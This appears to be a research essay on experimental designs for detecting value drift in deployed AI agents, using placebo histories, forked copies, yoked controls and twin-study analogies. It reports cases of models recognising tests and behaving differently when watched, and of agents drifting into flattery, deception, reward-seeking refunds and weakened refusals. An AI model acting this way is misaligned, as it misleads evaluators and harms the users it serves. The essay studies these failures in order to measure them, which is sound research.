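The judge's bias won't cancel out of the before-and-after comparison if the exposure changes something the judge reacts to. Six months of selling might make the assistant more effusive, and a judge might mistake its enthusiasm for dishonesty. Kaplan's scorer had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation when the question was about the model's. When he set those replies aside, the main results held but three marginal ones did not. Human raters who don't know which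 answers came before the exposure can check for this kind of error.

Answer length can distort margins as well as judges' assessments, and it has affected some studies of retraining misaligned models. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so a general shift towards longer replies could change M. Nadaf therefore paired answers whose lengths differed by at most 96 tokens. A tighter limit would have excluded the clearest cases, because strongly misaligned answers tended to be long.

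A placebo history controls for changes that any training might cause. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge classed 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. Neither dataset taught the model to do harm. Without a placebo, an experimenter studying harmful content would have compared the trained model only with the untouched starting model and attributed these side effects to that content.

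A model may also continue the pattern of the text around it. An assistant whose context window is full of pushy sales talk may write more of the same. To control for this, experimenters can ask the question in a new conversation and compare the full notes with notes that keep the facts but omit the sales talk. A model doesn't always imitate its context. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the advice itself. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers about self-interest stayed within one point of those it gave after correct exchanges, and none of its 194 answers to new medical questions was harmful. However, it ran out of tokens before answering another 46 medical questions, which Kaplan would have missed by counting only completed answers.

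### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves better in tests than in real use can defeat all of the behavioural instruments. The main danger for a before-and-after comparison is that the exposure changes how well the model recognises tests. After six months with real customers, the sales assistant might find artificial questions easier to spot, and it would then behave well in the second test even if it had become deceptive. Or its notes might make the second test look like ordinary work, so that it showed for the first time a willingness to deceive that it had all along. The exposure would then seem to have created that willingness.

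Current models are good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, while guessing would score 0.5. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models would recognise tests unprompted.

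Estimates of how often models recognise a test without being asked are lower and vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects several from developers' reports. Internal signs of recognition appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models extremely rarely mentioned being tested in its tasks, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

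*SayDo* (November 2026) is a benchmark in which models control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of episodes where they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of suspicion.

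Suspicion may not have caused the DeepSeek gap, because the most blatant hazards could be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more cautious. In one episode, a model considered refusing, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites better causal evidence from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its remarks about being tested, and in some cases it became more likely to misbehave.

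Kaplan's results are more reassuring. Two judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the most test-like questions about self-interest showed no more or less drift than the others. He did not study deliberate concealment, so his results can't rule it out. Experimenters can guard against the problem by taking test situations from real use and by measuring whether the model recognizes the tests at both readings, again on separate copies. If recognition has changed, a change in B is hard to interpret.

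### Measuring drift in reasoning with DRIFTLENS

Memory can change the reasons a model gives even when its answer still looks sensible. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Amazon, measured this on 422 questions about topics such as careers, money and relationships. The questions had no single correct answer, and three human annotators agreed that the asker's personal characteristics should not affect the reasoning.

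Fang and colleagues had a model answer each question twice, first without any memory and then with a short statement placed before the question. A second model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 values, grouped under social, practical, protective and personal concerns. The researchers then compared the two sequences of labels. For one of their scores, they found the best alignment between the sequences, allowing a step in one to match several in the other, and divided the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. A score of 0 means the sequences match, and higher scores mean more drift.

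Two runs without memory will also differ by chance, so Fang and colleagues first measured this noise floor. Their negative control was meaningless filler, extra spaces and punctuation, which raised drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.3 per cent over the floor, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their positive control was statements about major life events, such as bereavement or serious illness, which raised drift by 77.8 per cent.

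The experimental statements mentioned characteristics of the user, such as age, occupation or disability. Fang and colleagues call these persona cues, though they describe the user, not a character the model enacts. All ten kinds of cue increased drift in all four models. The effect ranged from 0.35 in GPT-OSS-120B to 0.98 in Qwen3-4B, measured in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In every model, it was clearly distinguishable from the effect of filler.

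The controls show that the instrument responds to more than chance and stray characters. They don't show that personal characteristics have any special influence, because the filler had no meaning. An irrelevant memory of the same length, such as the colour of the user's car, might shift the reasoning just as much, and would be closer to a placebo history. The drift score also has no direction, so it could show that the sales assistant now reasons differently, but not that it has become less honest. Because the cues were text in the context window, the results can't show whether any change would last once the cues were removed.

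### Following the whole trajectory

Measuring a system's values only before and after deployment can miss most of what happens in between. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators of continually learning systems should study how a system's behaviour changes over time, instead of relying on tests of one frozen release. They write the distribution of a system's outputs as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its memory and weights. A test at release measures behaviour only at the initial z. Copies that serve different users then move to different states, and each copy's replies affect what its users say next. For example, a pushy sales assistant may drive away the customers who would have objected.

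Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using simulated histories to learn which kinds of behaviour a system can develop and how often, because testing every copy after every update would be impractical. The same data could be used to train monitors to predict how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles to predicting an AI's behaviour from simulations, both known from the study of dynamical systems. Tiny differences between histories might grow until long-range forecasts fail, as they do for the weather. Or a system might have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that many paths lead into, and the simulations might never come near the dangerous one. A single example could demonstrate either problem, but no number of reassuring simulations could rule it out. It is not yet known how often real AI systems behave like this, and Pacchiardi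 and colleagues recommend studying systems already in use to find out.

Measuring an agent's values at intervals during deployment would help explain its behaviour as well as predict it. If an AI sales assistant's rate of false claims stayed at 3 per cent for four months and jumped to 10 per cent in the week the shop introduced sales bonuses, experimenters would know to investigate that week. The jump alone would not show whether the bonuses triggered an old disposition or quickly taught a new one. Similarly, if agents with many unrelated histories converge on the same misconduct (an "attractor"), the cause could be the memory software rather than a latent disposition in the model. Stored notes influence which notes an agent retrieves next, so an early habit can reinforce itself whichever model the agent uses.

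## Identical copies given different histories

If an AI sales assistant starts lying after six months in a shop, the shop's owner can't rerun those months to see whether it would have started lying anyway. Researchers can come close because they can copy an AI system exactly. In a fork, they give copies of one saved checkpoint different histories, then compare their behaviour. The copies start out identical, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from something that happened after the copying.

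### Running a fork

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the whole agent, including its weights, notes, prompts and software settings, and test it before any exposure.
2. Assign copies to histories at random.
3. Run several copies on each history, without letting them share memories or weight updates.
4. Freeze every copy at times chosen in advance, such as after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 conversations.
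5. Put the same held-out situations to all the frozen copies, using a fresh duplicate for each question, and don't tell the scorer which history an answer came from.

Skipping the first test can hide an early change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracked the values of people simulated by language models over many conversations, comparing each person's position in the first two conversations with their position over the whole record. By the strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of the people played by GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma-4-E4B drifted. Yet many people assigned balanced profiles came across as more concerned with survival than the researchers intended. Because the baseline included the first two conversations, the comparison couldn't detect a change that happened during them.

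Random assignment is useful even when the copies are identical, because the servers, dates and model versions they run on can differ. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested several models with and without conversation. For DeepSeek-V3, the copies that conversed ran under one of the provider's model names and the others ran under a different one, so a difference between the two groups could come from the model rather than the conversation.

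Freezing the copies at several points is better than freezing them once, because different measures can change at different speeds. In persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated positions early in a ten-round conversation, while their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on.

A fixed set of test situations can also miss differences between copies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that control simulated bodies, argues that the situations an agent gets itself into are part of what it has learned. For example, an agent with an unusual gait ends up in unusual positions. The study therefore compares ten separately trained agents on positions those agents reached. Experimenters could similarly collect awkward situations from all the sales assistants' logs and test each one on every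 copy except the one it came from.

A fork of the sales assistant needs these arms:

| Arm | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | The checkpoint sits in storage for six months | Whether the servers or the scoring changed |
| Placebo history | Similar conversations in which sales earn no reward | Whether length, practice or a full memory is enough |
| History of interest | Six months of rewarded selling | The effect under study |
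| Second history | Six months of tutoring that rewards flattery | Whether any rewarded job has the same effect |
| Repeats of every arm | Several copies on each history | How much copies differ by chance |

Zheng and colleagues ran something close to this full design, and their results show how much a placebo can matter. In groups of eight, copies of Qwen3-122B held 30 rounds of paired discussions about how to divide a public budget. Each copy had a private brief that favoured one of two approaches. Before and after the discussions, each copy took a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. A copy's drift score was the sum of the absolute changes in its scores on five traits.

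In the two budget scenarios, copies that conversed drifted by 1.68 and 1.63 points on average, copies that wrote the same number of replies alone drifted by 1.45 and 1.43, and copies that only read the brief drifted by 0.76 and 0.71. About three-quarters of the difference between conversing and only reading therefore appeared without a partner, and the rest was small enough to be chance. Zheng and colleagues measured drift with a personality profile, which is neither a measure of values nor a record of conduct.

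### The noise floor and the number of copies

The noise floor is how much copies with the same history differ by chance. In the budget experiment, copies with no brief and no conversation still drifted by about 1.2 and 1.0 points between questionnaires in the two scenarios, because the model's answers were partly random. Conversation added 0.49 and 0.65 points above that floor, compared with just over 0.9 when the brief-only copies were the baseline. The floor is uncertain because it came from only three runs in each scenario.

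This noise includes test noise, which is the variation between two tests of the same frozen copy, and history noise, which is the variation between copies that went through the same kind of history separately. When Zheng and colleagues removed the randomness from the questionnaire, the brief-only copies gave identical answers both times, but the copies that had conversed still drifted by more than a point. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measured both kinds of noise for a coding agent by testing one trained model twice and comparing three nearly identical training runs from the same checkpoint. The training runs agreed to within about two percentage points.

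If a copy answers k test questions and misbehaves at a rate of about p, the noise in its score is roughly

σ² = s² + p(1 − p)/k,

where s is the history noise and the second term is the test noise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d between two arms, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs about

n = 15.7 σ²/d²

copies in each arm. Suppose that the sales assistant makes false claims in about 10 per cent of test situations, and that history noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. These are invented numbers, but they give a total noise of 4.2 points with 100 questions. That is close to the 3.5 to 4.1 points that *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured in the success rates of four coding agents across repeated runs of 87 tasks. The number of copies needed in each arm is then:

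| True difference between histories | 100 questions per copy | 400 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 points | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 points | 71 | 45 | 36 |

Asking a hundred times as many questions only halves the number of copies needed, because extra questions don't reduce history noise. Detecting a 4-point difference with 100 questions takes 18 copies per arm, or 54 simulated deployments across the placebo and the two histories.

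The formula slightly underestimates how many copies small experiments need, so the smallest numbers in the table are one or two too low. Three copies per arm are also too few for a permutation test, which measures how often a random relabelling of the results would produce a difference as large as the real one. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, however large the effect. With four copies per arm there are 70 ways, and the minimum is about 0.03.

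The more outcomes an experimenter measures, the more likely one is to differ by chance. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) split repeated runs of the same coding agent into two halves and compared the agent with itself on six measures. At least one measure showed a false difference in 30.5 per cent of comparisons, but three or more did in only 0.8 per cent. A team testing for deception, flattery and concealment should therefore choose its main outcome in advance.

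Researchers can also easily overcount copies. A thousand conversations with one sales assistant measure that assistant precisely, but they still count as one copy. Ten assistants that share a memory bank are closer to one copy than to ten, because a single early accident can affect them all. Zheng and colleagues estimated that treating the eight agents in a conversation group as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

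### When agents choose their own histories

Suppose 20 copies of the sales assistant start work in identical shops. On the second day, one of them happens to flatter a customer and makes a sale. It writes a note that flattery works, retrieves the note the next day and flatters more people. Customers who enjoy flattery come back, and the others go elsewhere. After six months, this copy's history is full of rewarded flattery, largely because of its own earlier actions.

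The copies whose logs show the most rewarded flattery now flatter the most, but the rewards may not have taught them to, because a readiness to flatter also helped to produce the rewards. A child's inherited temperament can shape its upbringing in the same way (gene-environment correlation). Random assignment avoids this problem when comparing the sales job with the placebo, because no copy chose its job, but not when comparing copies in the same job.

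In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) demonstrated this kind of loop in a simulation without a language model. The agents started with identical tables of probabilities for moving between states such as calm and impulsive. After each social encounter, an agent reviewed its own behaviour and edited its table. Over 30 runs, these agents settled into distinct, stable personalities, while agents whose reviews never changed their tables did not.

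An agent's starting disposition can also determine how much it takes from experience. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Each agent could edit a file describing its character. Weaker models absorbed little from the site, while MiniMax-M2.1 actively rewrote its file. Agents whose file included an instruction to put security first mostly left the file alone.

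A yoked control removes the agent's influence over its own history. One copy, the leader, works in the shop as usual. A second copy from the same checkpoint receives the leader's history, regardless of what it would have done itself. If both end up equally deceptive, the content of the history was enough to cause the change. If only the leader changes, the change probably depended on acting and seeing the consequences.

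With AI agents, the experimenter has to decide how much of the leader's history to pass on to the second copy. If the second copy receives everything, including the leader's replies, notes and weight updates, it is a duplicate of the leader, and comparing them is pointless. It is more useful to pass on only what came from outside, such as customers' questions and ratings, and let the second copy write its own replies and notes. The ratings it receives then don't depend on its own conduct. A five-star rating that the leader earned by exaggerating may follow an honest answer from the second copy and so reward honesty. The experimenter needs many yoked pairs to average out such accidents.

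*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) used a version of this control with pairs of small networks that learned to send each other signals. Normally, a network received its own last signal back as an input. In the yoked condition, it instead received a signal it had sent at the same point in another episode. Each signal and each silence still occurred exactly as often, but the feedback was no longer connected to what the network was currently doing.

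The Moltbook experiment included part of a yoked control. Liu and colleagues gave the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten to MiniMax itself and three other models, then tried to trick all four with instructions hidden in 30 web pages. With the file, the attacks' success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent for Qwen3-32B and from 23 to 13 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the other two models, the number of successful attacks changed by one. Another agent's experience, passed on as text, apparently made Qwen and DeepSeek safer. But it isn't clear that the time on Moltbook mattered, because there was no comparison with a file of similar length from an agent that had spent 48 hours elsewhere.

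Geng and colleagues compared chosen and assigned histories by having models either do their own research or read political texts that the researchers had picked. All six models changed their stated positions less after their own research. GPT-5's change was 13.5 per cent after the assigned texts and 1.7 per cent after its own research, but its choices of action changed about equally often (10.1 and 9.9 per cent). Stated positions may have changed less because the models chose sources that agreed with them, or because the research left less text in their context. Giving one copy the sources that another had chosen would help to separate these explanations.

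### Results so far

Most experiments that resemble a fork leave out some of its arms, and most of them measure behaviour rather than values.

MEMDRIFT, a benchmark by Dabas and colleagues, has one of the best placebo controls. It compares agents that have no stored notes, neutral notes or biased notes about a trait such as impatience. The neutral notes match the biased ones in structure, length and detail but had little effect, so merely having stored notes can't explain most of the drift.

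Dabas and colleagues also swapped biased notes between tasks, so that the notes shared no wording with the request or the available settings. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85 per cent of the original effect remained, but for GPT-5.4 only 41 per cent. More than half of the effect on GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have depended on matching words, as when a note about flying economy leads an agent to choose an "economy" setting. The reported rates measure behaviour rather than values. They are also worst cases, because the researchers had refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible.

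Stated positions on moral dilemmas are closer to values, but the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues had no placebo conversation. GPT-OSS-120B changed its position in 22.8 to 24.4 per cent of cases, whether another model debated it or used any of five persuasion techniques, which ranged from presenting information to appealing to empathy. All six approaches may have been equally persuasive, but without that comparison, the similar rates could also reflect chance or the length of the conversation.

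*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how longer histories affect safety behaviour. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and summarised the strategies it had learned. With these summaries in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 per cent. It produced harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent, and in the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor produced harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. The study had no placebo, and any long text about solving coding problems might make a coding agent more willing to attempt the next request.

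Safety also seemed to decline at different speeds under memory and training. When Shao and colleagues trained two smaller models on tasks the models had generated, safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer service job, by contrast, an agent with memory, built on Qwen2.5-72B, stayed stable until its safety suddenly collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

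One event could plausibly change an agent this way, but the evidence is thin. Shao and colleagues describe a single 100-round simulation and tested the agent with ten queries at a time, so each answer moved the result by ten points. Restarting 20 copies of the agent from round 50 would show how often the collapse happens. If most of them collapsed, including those that never met the unreasonable customer, the refund would look much less important.

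Testing copies with no exposure can show that some of the misconduct was there from the start. In a related test by Shao and colleagues, none of the models behaved unsafely without memories of past work. When Liu and colleagues later ran a similar test on 11 newer models, ten gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80 per cent of sales cases without memories and in 70 to 100 per cent with them. In customer service, all but one of the 11 gave no unsafe answers without memories, and ten gave them in 90 or 100 per cent of cases with memories. The memories seem to have strengthened an existing tendency in sales, and either triggered or created one in customer service.

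In *Entropy in Conversational AI*, Cochinescu (2026) ran an experiment much like a twin study. A program kept a hidden state of 12 numbers, covering writing style and topics of interest, and used it to steer a text generator. At each turn, the program took in a few new items that suited its current state, and the state moved towards them. Some pairs of twins started in the same state and had different histories. Others had the same history and differed only by small random disturbances, so the differences between them gave the noise floor. Even these pairs slowly drifted apart, so experimenters need to measure the floor again at every freeze.

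To compare twins, Cochinescu averaged the style of a batch of answers from each and subtracted the difference that chance alone would produce:

D = |A − B| − (H_A + H_B)/(2√2).

A and B are the twins' average scores on a feature of style, and H_A and H_B are the differences between the average scores of the two halves of each twin's batch. The formula includes the √2 because the average of half a batch is noisier than the average of a whole one.

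The first version used an artificial text generator instead of a language model. With ten pairs in each condition, twins with different histories ended up 1.87 times as far apart as twins with the same history, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 5.07. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result doesn't establish that history mattered. A later run used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16 pairs. Different histories added 0.003 to the distance, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.011 to 0.019. Cochinescu had calculated a 97 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.039, so an effect that large is unlikely in this setup. The experiment provides little evidence about values, because it measured writing style and the model never saw its earlier conversations.

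Political attitudes are closer to values. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Alex Imas and his colleagues ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a document for a simulated manager. In half the sessions the manager accepted the work quickly, and in the other half the manager demanded five or six revisions of adequate work without explaining what was wrong. Models that had done the repetitive work rated the legitimacy of the social system lower, by about 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, notes that models wrote after repetitive work shifted the attitudes of new copies that had only light work.

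### Distinguishing a trigger from a lesson

Giving identical copies different histories can show that the history made the difference, but not whether it created a disposition or triggered a latent one. In the overwork experiment, the manager's rejections contained no political argument, so they can hardly have taught the models to want society restructured. Imas and his co-authors suggest that the models adopted characters associated with that kind of work, whose opinions were already in the training data. But the gap between the two groups would look the same if the sessions had created those opinions.

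Giving further copies several unrelated histories helps to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that one job rewards exaggeration in sales, another rewards flattery in tutoring and a third rewards hiding failed tests in programming. The experimenter then measures all three habits, in new situations, in every copy. These invented numbers show the increase over placebo, in percentage points:

| History | Exaggerates | Flatters | Hides mistakes |
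|---|---|---|---|
| *If one latent disposition is responsible* | | | |
| Sales | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Tutoring | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Programming | 19 | 9 | 16 |
| *If each history creates its own disposition* | | | |
| Sales | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Tutoring | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| Programming | 1 | 2 | 18 |

In practice, the experimenter would measure many more behaviours and calculate how strongly the profiles of different histories correlate. The correlation between repeats of the same history is the highest the experimenter should expect. If repeats correlate at 0.8 and unrelated histories at 0.7, nearly all of the stable profile is shared across histories. Each history needs its own placebo copies for this calculation, because if the experimenter subtracts the same placebo scores from every profile, chance errors in those scores will make the profiles look alike.

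The copies might share a profile for reasons other than a latent disposition. They might have learned the same lesson in all three jobs, for example to please whoever gives the ratings. General damage could also look the same in all three. Shao and colleagues found that models lost some of their safety training even when the tasks they generated for themselves contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Adding an unrelated history with no rewards for pleasing anyone would test the first explanation, and measuring general ability alongside refusals would help test the second.

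Zheng and colleagues provide a little evidence that the way copies changed depended on the topic they discussed. After discussing community grants, copies became more extraverted and more neurotic than those that only read the brief. After discussing a workforce budget, they became less agreeable and less open. However, each topic had only one placebo of a similar kind, and personality scores may not behave like values.

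A match between a copy's profile and its history is not conclusive evidence that the history created the profile, because pretraining may have supplied a different character to suit each job. Experimenters can make this explanation less likely by rewarding a combination of traits that few characters would show, such as exaggerating battery life while being scrupulously honest about prices. If the copies show the same combination with new products and in new kinds of work, they probably learned it from the history.

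## Twin and adoption studies as templates

Giving identical copies of a sales assistant different histories can show the effect of those histories, but not how much the starting model mattered, because every copy has the same one. Researchers in behavioural genetics, the study of how genes and environments produce differences between people, have faced a similar problem for about a century. Families differ in both their genes and their circumstances, so researchers compare relatives who share known amounts of each.

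### Dividing the variation between people

Twin studies usually start with the ACE model, which divides the variance of a trait (how widely people differ in it) into three parts. A is the additive effect of genes, the sum of many separate genetic contributions. C is the environment that twins share, such as their parents' income. E is the environment they don't share, such as separate friends or illnesses, plus measurement error. As proportions of the total variance, the parts are written h², c² and e², and they add up to 1. The trait's heritability is h².

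Identical twins have the same genes and the same home, so the correlation between them should be

r_identical = h² + c².

Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people:

r_fraternal = ½h² + c².

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c² and leaves half of h². Doubling the result gives

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal).

The same equations give c² = 2r_fraternal − r_identical and e² = 1 − r_identical.

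Suppose scores for impulsiveness correlate at 0.70 in identical twins and 0.45 in fraternal twins (invented numbers). Heritability is twice the difference, or 0.50. The shared environment accounts for 0.20 of the variance, and the remaining 0.30 is unshared environment and error.

Doubling the difference also doubles its uncertainty. A formula in Arbet, McGue and Basu (2018), *A Robust and Unified Framework for Estimating Heritability in Twin Studies*, would give this estimate a standard error of 0.13 with 200 pairs of each kind, so the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.24 to 0.76. In their simulations, intervals calculated this way could miss the true value too often, particularly for traits that don't follow a bell curve. Serious misconduct in AI models is probably such a trait, with most rates near zero and a few much higher.

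For traits that are either present or absent, geneticists usually assume that each person has a hidden, continuous liability and shows the trait when it passes a threshold. Holst, Scheike and Hjelmborg (2014), in *The Liability Threshold Model for Censored Twin Data*, apply this model to prostate cancer. An earlier study of Nordic twins had found that when one twin had the disease, the other also had it in 21 per cent of identical pairs and 6 per cent of fraternal pairs. A man just below the threshold looks as healthy as one far below it. An audit could similarly fail to distinguish two models that never misbehave in tests, even if a small influence would be enough to make one of them misbehave.

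The ACE equations sometimes give impossible answers. If the correlations were 0.70 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, the shared environment would account for −0.10 of the variance. Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* that the usual remedy is to add dominance, an interaction between the two copies of a gene. Fraternal twins share only a quarter of its effects. Adding dominance leaves four unknowns and three equations, so researchers have to assume that either dominance or the shared environment is negligible.

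Raghav and colleagues also accounted for the measurement error in E. They studied brain connectivity in 116 identical and 63 fraternal twin pairs, and compared two scans of each person to estimate how much of the apparent difference between twins was noise. AI researchers can estimate noise in the same way by testing a frozen copy of the model twice.

### What adoption adds

Twins who grow up together share both genes and a home, so their effects have to be separated statistically, whereas adoption separates them physically. If identical twins grow up in unrelated homes, any correlation between them should come from their genes, so it estimates h² directly. If genetically unrelated children grow up in one home, their correlation estimates c². In the impulsiveness example, the first correlation should be 0.50 and the second 0.20. If the observed correlations are very different from these values,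 something is wrong with the model. Holst and colleagues note that adding adopted twins can identify components that ordinary twin studies can't, although it makes it harder to determine which environments people share.

Adoption also interrupts what parents pass on by example and teaching, which can greatly affect estimates of heritability. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, report that estimates of the heritability of IQ fall from the standard range of 0.5–0.8 to 0.29–0.42 when statistical models include cultural transmission from parent to child.

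Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies may choose homes that resemble the birth family, which again makes genes and upbringing hard to separate. Adopted children also have experiences from before the adoption that can leave traces. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that neural speech models that learned one language and then switched completely to another kept traces of the first. A researcher who treated everything before an adoption as heredity would wrongly attribute such traces to genes. In AI experiments, "heredity" likewise means everything before the chosen checkpoint, including any earlier deployment.

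### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for heritability assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments, at least in ways that affect the trait. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike because they look the same, and this makes the twins more similar in the trait, the formula counts the added similarity as genetic. If the identical-twin correlation rises by 0.05 as a result, the heritability estimate will be 0.10 too high, and the estimates of the two environmental shares will each be 0.05 too low.

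Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, question the common estimate that schizophrenia is about 80 per cent heritable, arguing that the assumption is unlikely to hold for schizophrenia if identical twins have more similar experiences of bullying, abuse and neglect. One reply is that the assumption fails only when identical twins' experiences are more alike for environmental rather than genetic reasons, as *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* explains. There is also some evidence against a related bias. *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors* found that parents' beliefs about whether their twins were identical didn't affect how they described the children's eating. But that result concerns what parents report,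 and they might still treat identical twins more alike.

The ACE model also assumes that genes and environments vary independently, but often they don't, which geneticists call gene-environment correlation. Musical parents may give a child both musical genes and instruments at home. A cheerful baby gets more smiles from strangers, and a teenager who likes reading spends more time in libraries. Twin studies count much of the benefit of libraries as genetic, because identical twins tend to seek out the same places. A sales assistant that attracts customers who enjoy flattery likewise influences its own environment, which is why forks need yoked controls.

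Gene-environment interaction, in which the effect of an environment depends on a person's genes, is the most serious problem in applying the ACE model to latent dispositions. Stich describes people who fall ill only if they swallow an unusual chemical. If this susceptibility is genetic and the chemical is in some towns' water, both twins in a family drink it or neither does. Identical twins then fall ill together more often than fraternal twins, and the model counts the interaction as genetic. If people instead come across the chemical by accident, one identical twin may fall ill and the other not, and the model counts the same interaction as unshared environment.

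The same latent disposition can appear inherited in one study and acquired in another, depending on how its trigger is distributed. If every model in a study encounters the trigger, misconduct varies only with the model and appears inherited. If the trigger occurs in only some histories, misconduct also varies between copies of the same model and appears acquired.

### Why heritability says little about one individual

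Heritability describes differences within a particular population. Estimates for height are often around 80 per cent, but *From observational to dynamic genetics* warns that this doesn't mean 80 per cent of one person's height comes from their genes. Suppose genetic differences alone would give heights a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, and differences in diet and health alone would give 3 centimetres. The variances are 36 and 9, so heritability is 36/45, or 80 per cent. If food becomes scarce for part of the population and the environmental standard deviation doubles to 6 centimetres, heritability falls to 50 per cent, although nobody's genes have changed.

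Real heritability estimates change in this way too. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2021), in *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics*, expect height to become more heritable as societies grow richer and fewer people go hungry. Research cited in *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* found that the heritability of young children's IQ rose as their environments became less varied.

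Low heritability doesn't mean that genes are unimportant. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* points out that genes build the human hand, but most variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with machines and power tools. A highly heritable trait can still change with the environment. Lala and Feldman note that average IQ in the United States rose by 18 points between 1947 and 2002, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

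All of these misreadings are possible with AI. In a group of identical sales assistants, the weights explain none of the variation in deceptiveness, even if every assistant's willingness to deceive came from its original training. If a hundred different models all do the same sales job, the job explains none of the variation, even if it made every one of them more deceptive. A finding that "the model explains 70 per cent of deceptive behaviour" would therefore depend on which models and histories the researchers chose. It also wouldn't explain why a particular assistant lied about a speaker.

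### Counterparts in AI

| In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|
| Genes | The starting model's weights |
| Upbringing and later experience | Deployment history |
| Identical twins | Copies of one checkpoint |
| Siblings | Models trained separately on the same data |
| Adoption | One model continuing with another's history |

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that twins (copies of one pretraining run) agree far more closely in their refusal behaviour than siblings (separate runs on the same data), with correlations of 0.984 and 0.811. Researchers can sometimes study existing siblings instead of training their own. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) released six siblings for each of three model architectures, all trained on the same web text and each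 saved at 73 points during training.

The twin-study formula for heritability can't be applied to AI models. It doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins because fraternal twins share half of their variable genes, and nobody knows what fraction of its dispositions a model shares with a sibling model. AI researchers don't need the formula, because they can create the equivalent of identical twins raised apart. They can take two copies of each of many starting models and give every copy a randomly drawn deployment history. The correlation between paired copies then directly estimates the share of variation in dispositions that comes from the starting model.

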